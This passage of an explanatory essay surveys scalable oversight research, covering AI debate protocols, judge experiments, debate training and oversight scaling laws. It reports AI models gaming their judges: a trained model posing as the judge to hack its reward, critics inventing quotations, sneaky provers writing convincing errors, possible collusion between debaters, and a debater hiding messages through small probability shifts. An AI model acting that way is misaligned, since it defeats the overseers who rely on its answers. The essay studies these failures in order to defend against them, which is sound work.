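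Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that the quick test is a far easier problem than factoring. But they had no such answer for physics, where they found that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would be true about half the time even if the main answer were wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. This produces a large tree of plausible claims with a few errors in it, and the debater doesn't know where they are.

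An obfuscated argument looks nearly the same to the judge as an honest argument with no wrong steps, because almost all of its steps are correct. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

This weakens Christiano's earlier reply to Wentworth, which relied on faults being easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. In these cases nobody can point them out, even if they would be easy to confirm. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument that passes a debate only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to stay valid despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be based on either kind of argument.

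### Rejecting fragile arguments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, builds on this distinction but drops the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob looks for a wrong one. The aim is that an honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes, and that people judge a fixed number of steps however long the argument is. For example, a person might read a few sentences from a contract of any length.

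Alice has to do the extra work. If she has written software, she has to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. If she solved a problem using concepts that people lack, the full explanation could be too long to write.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting Alice's claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob could assign a low probability to both of Alice's statements. She doesn't know which is false either, so she can't show that he has underestimated a particular one, and he wins without finding the error.

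Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument with many delicate steps. The protocol therefore accepts only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average, so the protocol could still give wrong answers to a small share of questions. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the earlier main theorem, which defined stability wrongly.

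The three researchers who found the error then designed a new protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either choose a claim to examine or object that Alice's argument is too fragile. In the paper's example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the relevant published papers support it and are correct.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim by picking one at random. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion. Bob can then object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses.

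Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ. If Bob chooses well among the claims, he is guaranteed a 1/ρ chance of exposing a lie. In the 66-paper case, ρ is 4. If each claim rests on further claims, d levels deep, one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, where each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate. About 300 independent debates would expose the lie with 99% probability.

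Unlike the previous protocol, this one works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for such problems if it uses human judgement only by consulting it.

The restriction to robust arguments is reasonable for a literature review, where one bad paper shouldn't settle the matter, but it fits safety much less well. If a rota is safe only when 200 requirements all hold, one false claim makes it unsafe, and ρ is 200. Bob can still win at once if he knows that the anaesthetist is missing, but if he doesn't know where the fault is, he has to search for it, as he would without the protocol.

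All of these protocols also treat the human answer at the bottom as correct. They reduce how many judgements people have to make, but don't correct an error that people would make every time.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In early experiments, debaters could read a text, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. This imitates a difference in ability without weakening the judge's reasoning. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues held longer debates between people, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy was 74%. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges of debates between language models were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

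Part of this gain probably came from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the text. Some comparisons also made the single adviser look worse by forcing it to defend answers it would not have given.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people who were not experts to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. These judges chose first on their own and again after reading a debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers did not hide any text from the judges, but arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general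 topic.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser who answered the judge's questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. A weighted vote among several judges who had read a debate did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is encouraging, but judges who read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time when choosing between two options. The groups also started from different levels, and after the arguments they were about nine points apart, less than the 16-point rise suggests.

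Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges in the same study. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The results matter because developers will probably use AI judges for most debates in training, which people won't have time to judge.

Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI judge benefits from a critic's help. In their setup, one model answers a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge's score, which weighs correct and incorrect answers equally, rose by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and didn't change significantly for the other two.

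In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single independent critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

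### Training against a critic

The experiments so far used finished models. Training is a harder test because it gives a system many chances to learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the reward by judging each answer eight times. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

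Without a critic, the trained model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy fell while the reward rose. This is overoptimisation again, with an AI judge's approval as U and correct answers as V.

In the debate version, the same model played a critic, Bob, who got a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The posing stopped, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy also didn't fall after the peak, which is more useful than the peak itself because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

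But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and Alice began using capital letters and making accusations. Letting Alice reply still made the verdicts more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

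*Prover-verifier training* tries to make the answers themselves easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment in 2024, using school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that the verifier would also accept. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier faced increasingly convincing mistakes.

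People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore produced both clearer solutions and more convincing wrong ones, so a developer has to be sure which prover a model resembles. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 successor for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

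### When the gap in ability grows

The most important question is whether an evaluator can keep up with much stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to estimate this. If the overseer's rating at a task is G and the other system's is H, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

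An overseer with an equal rating succeeds 50% of the time. One 400 points behind at the task succeeds about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind about 1%.

A system's rating at a task may not rise in step with its general ability. In the main debate test, which used questions that often attract false answers, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges were better at finding the truth. The pattern was worse in the test of finding hidden faults in code, where extra ability helped the system that inserted the faults more than the one that looked for them, mainly because stronger systems more often wrote code that worked.

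Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so a chain of four links that each succeed 85% of the time succeeds only 52% of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% in finding hidden faults in code. These rates fall for stronger systems.

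The figures are extrapolated from simple games between models that are now old to systems that nobody tested. They also assume that the debaters really oppose each other. The estimates are still a useful warning, because even the most favourable game gave odds close to a coin toss.

### Answers that survive criticism

Marro and colleagues designed a test for the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer supply trusted answers. It works as follows:

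1. One model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model tries to find a fault in either, and a single valid criticism removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question. The first either accepts this answer or points to a specific error, with evidence such as a counterexample.
3. A panel of other models rules on the criticism. If they disagree, people decide, looking only at the disputed claim, the evidence and the arguments about it.

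An answer is *critique-resilient* if no valid criticism of it emerges. Critics may also object that an answer leaves out steps needed to check it, so making an answer obscure doesn't protect it from criticism. Marro and colleagues used this method to rank eight models on mathematics. The rankings were stable and correlated well with those from ordinary tests.

A valid criticism shows that an answer is wrong, but a wrong answer can survive if the critics miss its errors. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. If the critics catch 80% of the wrong answers and reject no correct ones, 76 answers survive, of which six (8%) are wrong. If they catch only 20%, 94 survive, of which 24 (26%) are wrong. The solver looks better with the weaker critics because more of its answers survive, and nobody can calculate either error rate without trusted answers.

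The agreement with ordinary tests is some evidence that the critics were good enough on these questions. But ordinary tests exist only where someone knows the answers, so they can't measure how many errors the critics would miss on harder problems.

### Shared blind spots and who checks the checker

A critic adds little if it overlooks the same things as the solver. Kenton and colleagues used one model with different instructions for both Alice and Bob in their debate experiments, and Carro and colleagues also used two copies of one model. If the model has never learned that a certain shift pattern exhausts nurses, neither copy will mention it. Rewarding Bob for finding faults encourages him to look for them but doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

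Even a critic with different blind spots can become less useful during training, because the solver learns which faults the critic misses. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not train along with the solver was no better than having no critic, or was worse. A critic that keeps learning can look for new faults, but it gives developers a second changing system to worry about.

The critic also needs checking. Debate partly solves this problem, since the judge doesn't have to trust Bob. When Bob says that the anaesthetist is on leave, the manager can look at the calendar without needing a third system to confirm it. This protects the manager against false accusations, but not when Bob says nothing, which might mean that the rota is safe or that he missed the fault. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

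In practice the chain may not end with a person. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says that, to read the output of one of the company's Astra models, "we have really no choice but to ask another astra". Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Asking a second model to assess the output lacks the features that make debate promising, such as opposed rewards and claims small enough for a person to check.

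### True statements that still mislead

Debate is meant to produce correct verdicts, but the judge also learns other things from the arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate for its own purposes.

Suppose the question is whether a rota gives every nurse enough rest. It does, and Alice can choose from hundreds of true examples to prove it. If she mostly picks nurses from one staffing agency, the manager may get the impression that this agency's staff are unusually reliable. Bob has nothing to refute, because the verdict is correct and every statement is true.

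Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version in which Alice has to report a probability at each step of a debate. The rules allow small inaccuracies because human judgements vary, so she can shift each report slightly up or down to hint at the answer to an unrelated question. No single shift is large enough to make her lose the debate, but the information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

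They propose that the other debater also look for shifts that persist over many steps, which limits this strategy but takes more work to check. Their result is a proof of concept, and they did not test whether such hints change what people believe. Still, it shows a gap in the usual guarantees, which cover only the question under debate, while a manager who reads hundreds of debates a year will also form opinions about agencies, suppliers and the AI system itself.

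### Tasks without small checkable steps

Marro and colleagues limit their method mainly to fields where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can confirm from a short excerpt. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify, since a counterexample or a failed test can show that an answer is wrong. Subjective evaluation, for example, does not qualify.

Much expert judgement has a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may rest on years of experience. An experienced doctor may correctly judge that a rota won't work, yet lose a debate to an opponent with neater arguments.

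Splitting such judgements into pieces can also make them less reliable. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A person who sees only one step may not know how the rest of the argument depends on it.

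Kenton and colleagues say the most important next test for debate training is on tasks without clear right answers. They expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible story on such tasks. In the health ministry's 40-year plan, debaters could expose a wrong population figure or a medical school that the budget left out. But if they disagree about whether people will still want to become doctors in 2060, they won't reach a fact the minister could look up, however many times they divide the question.
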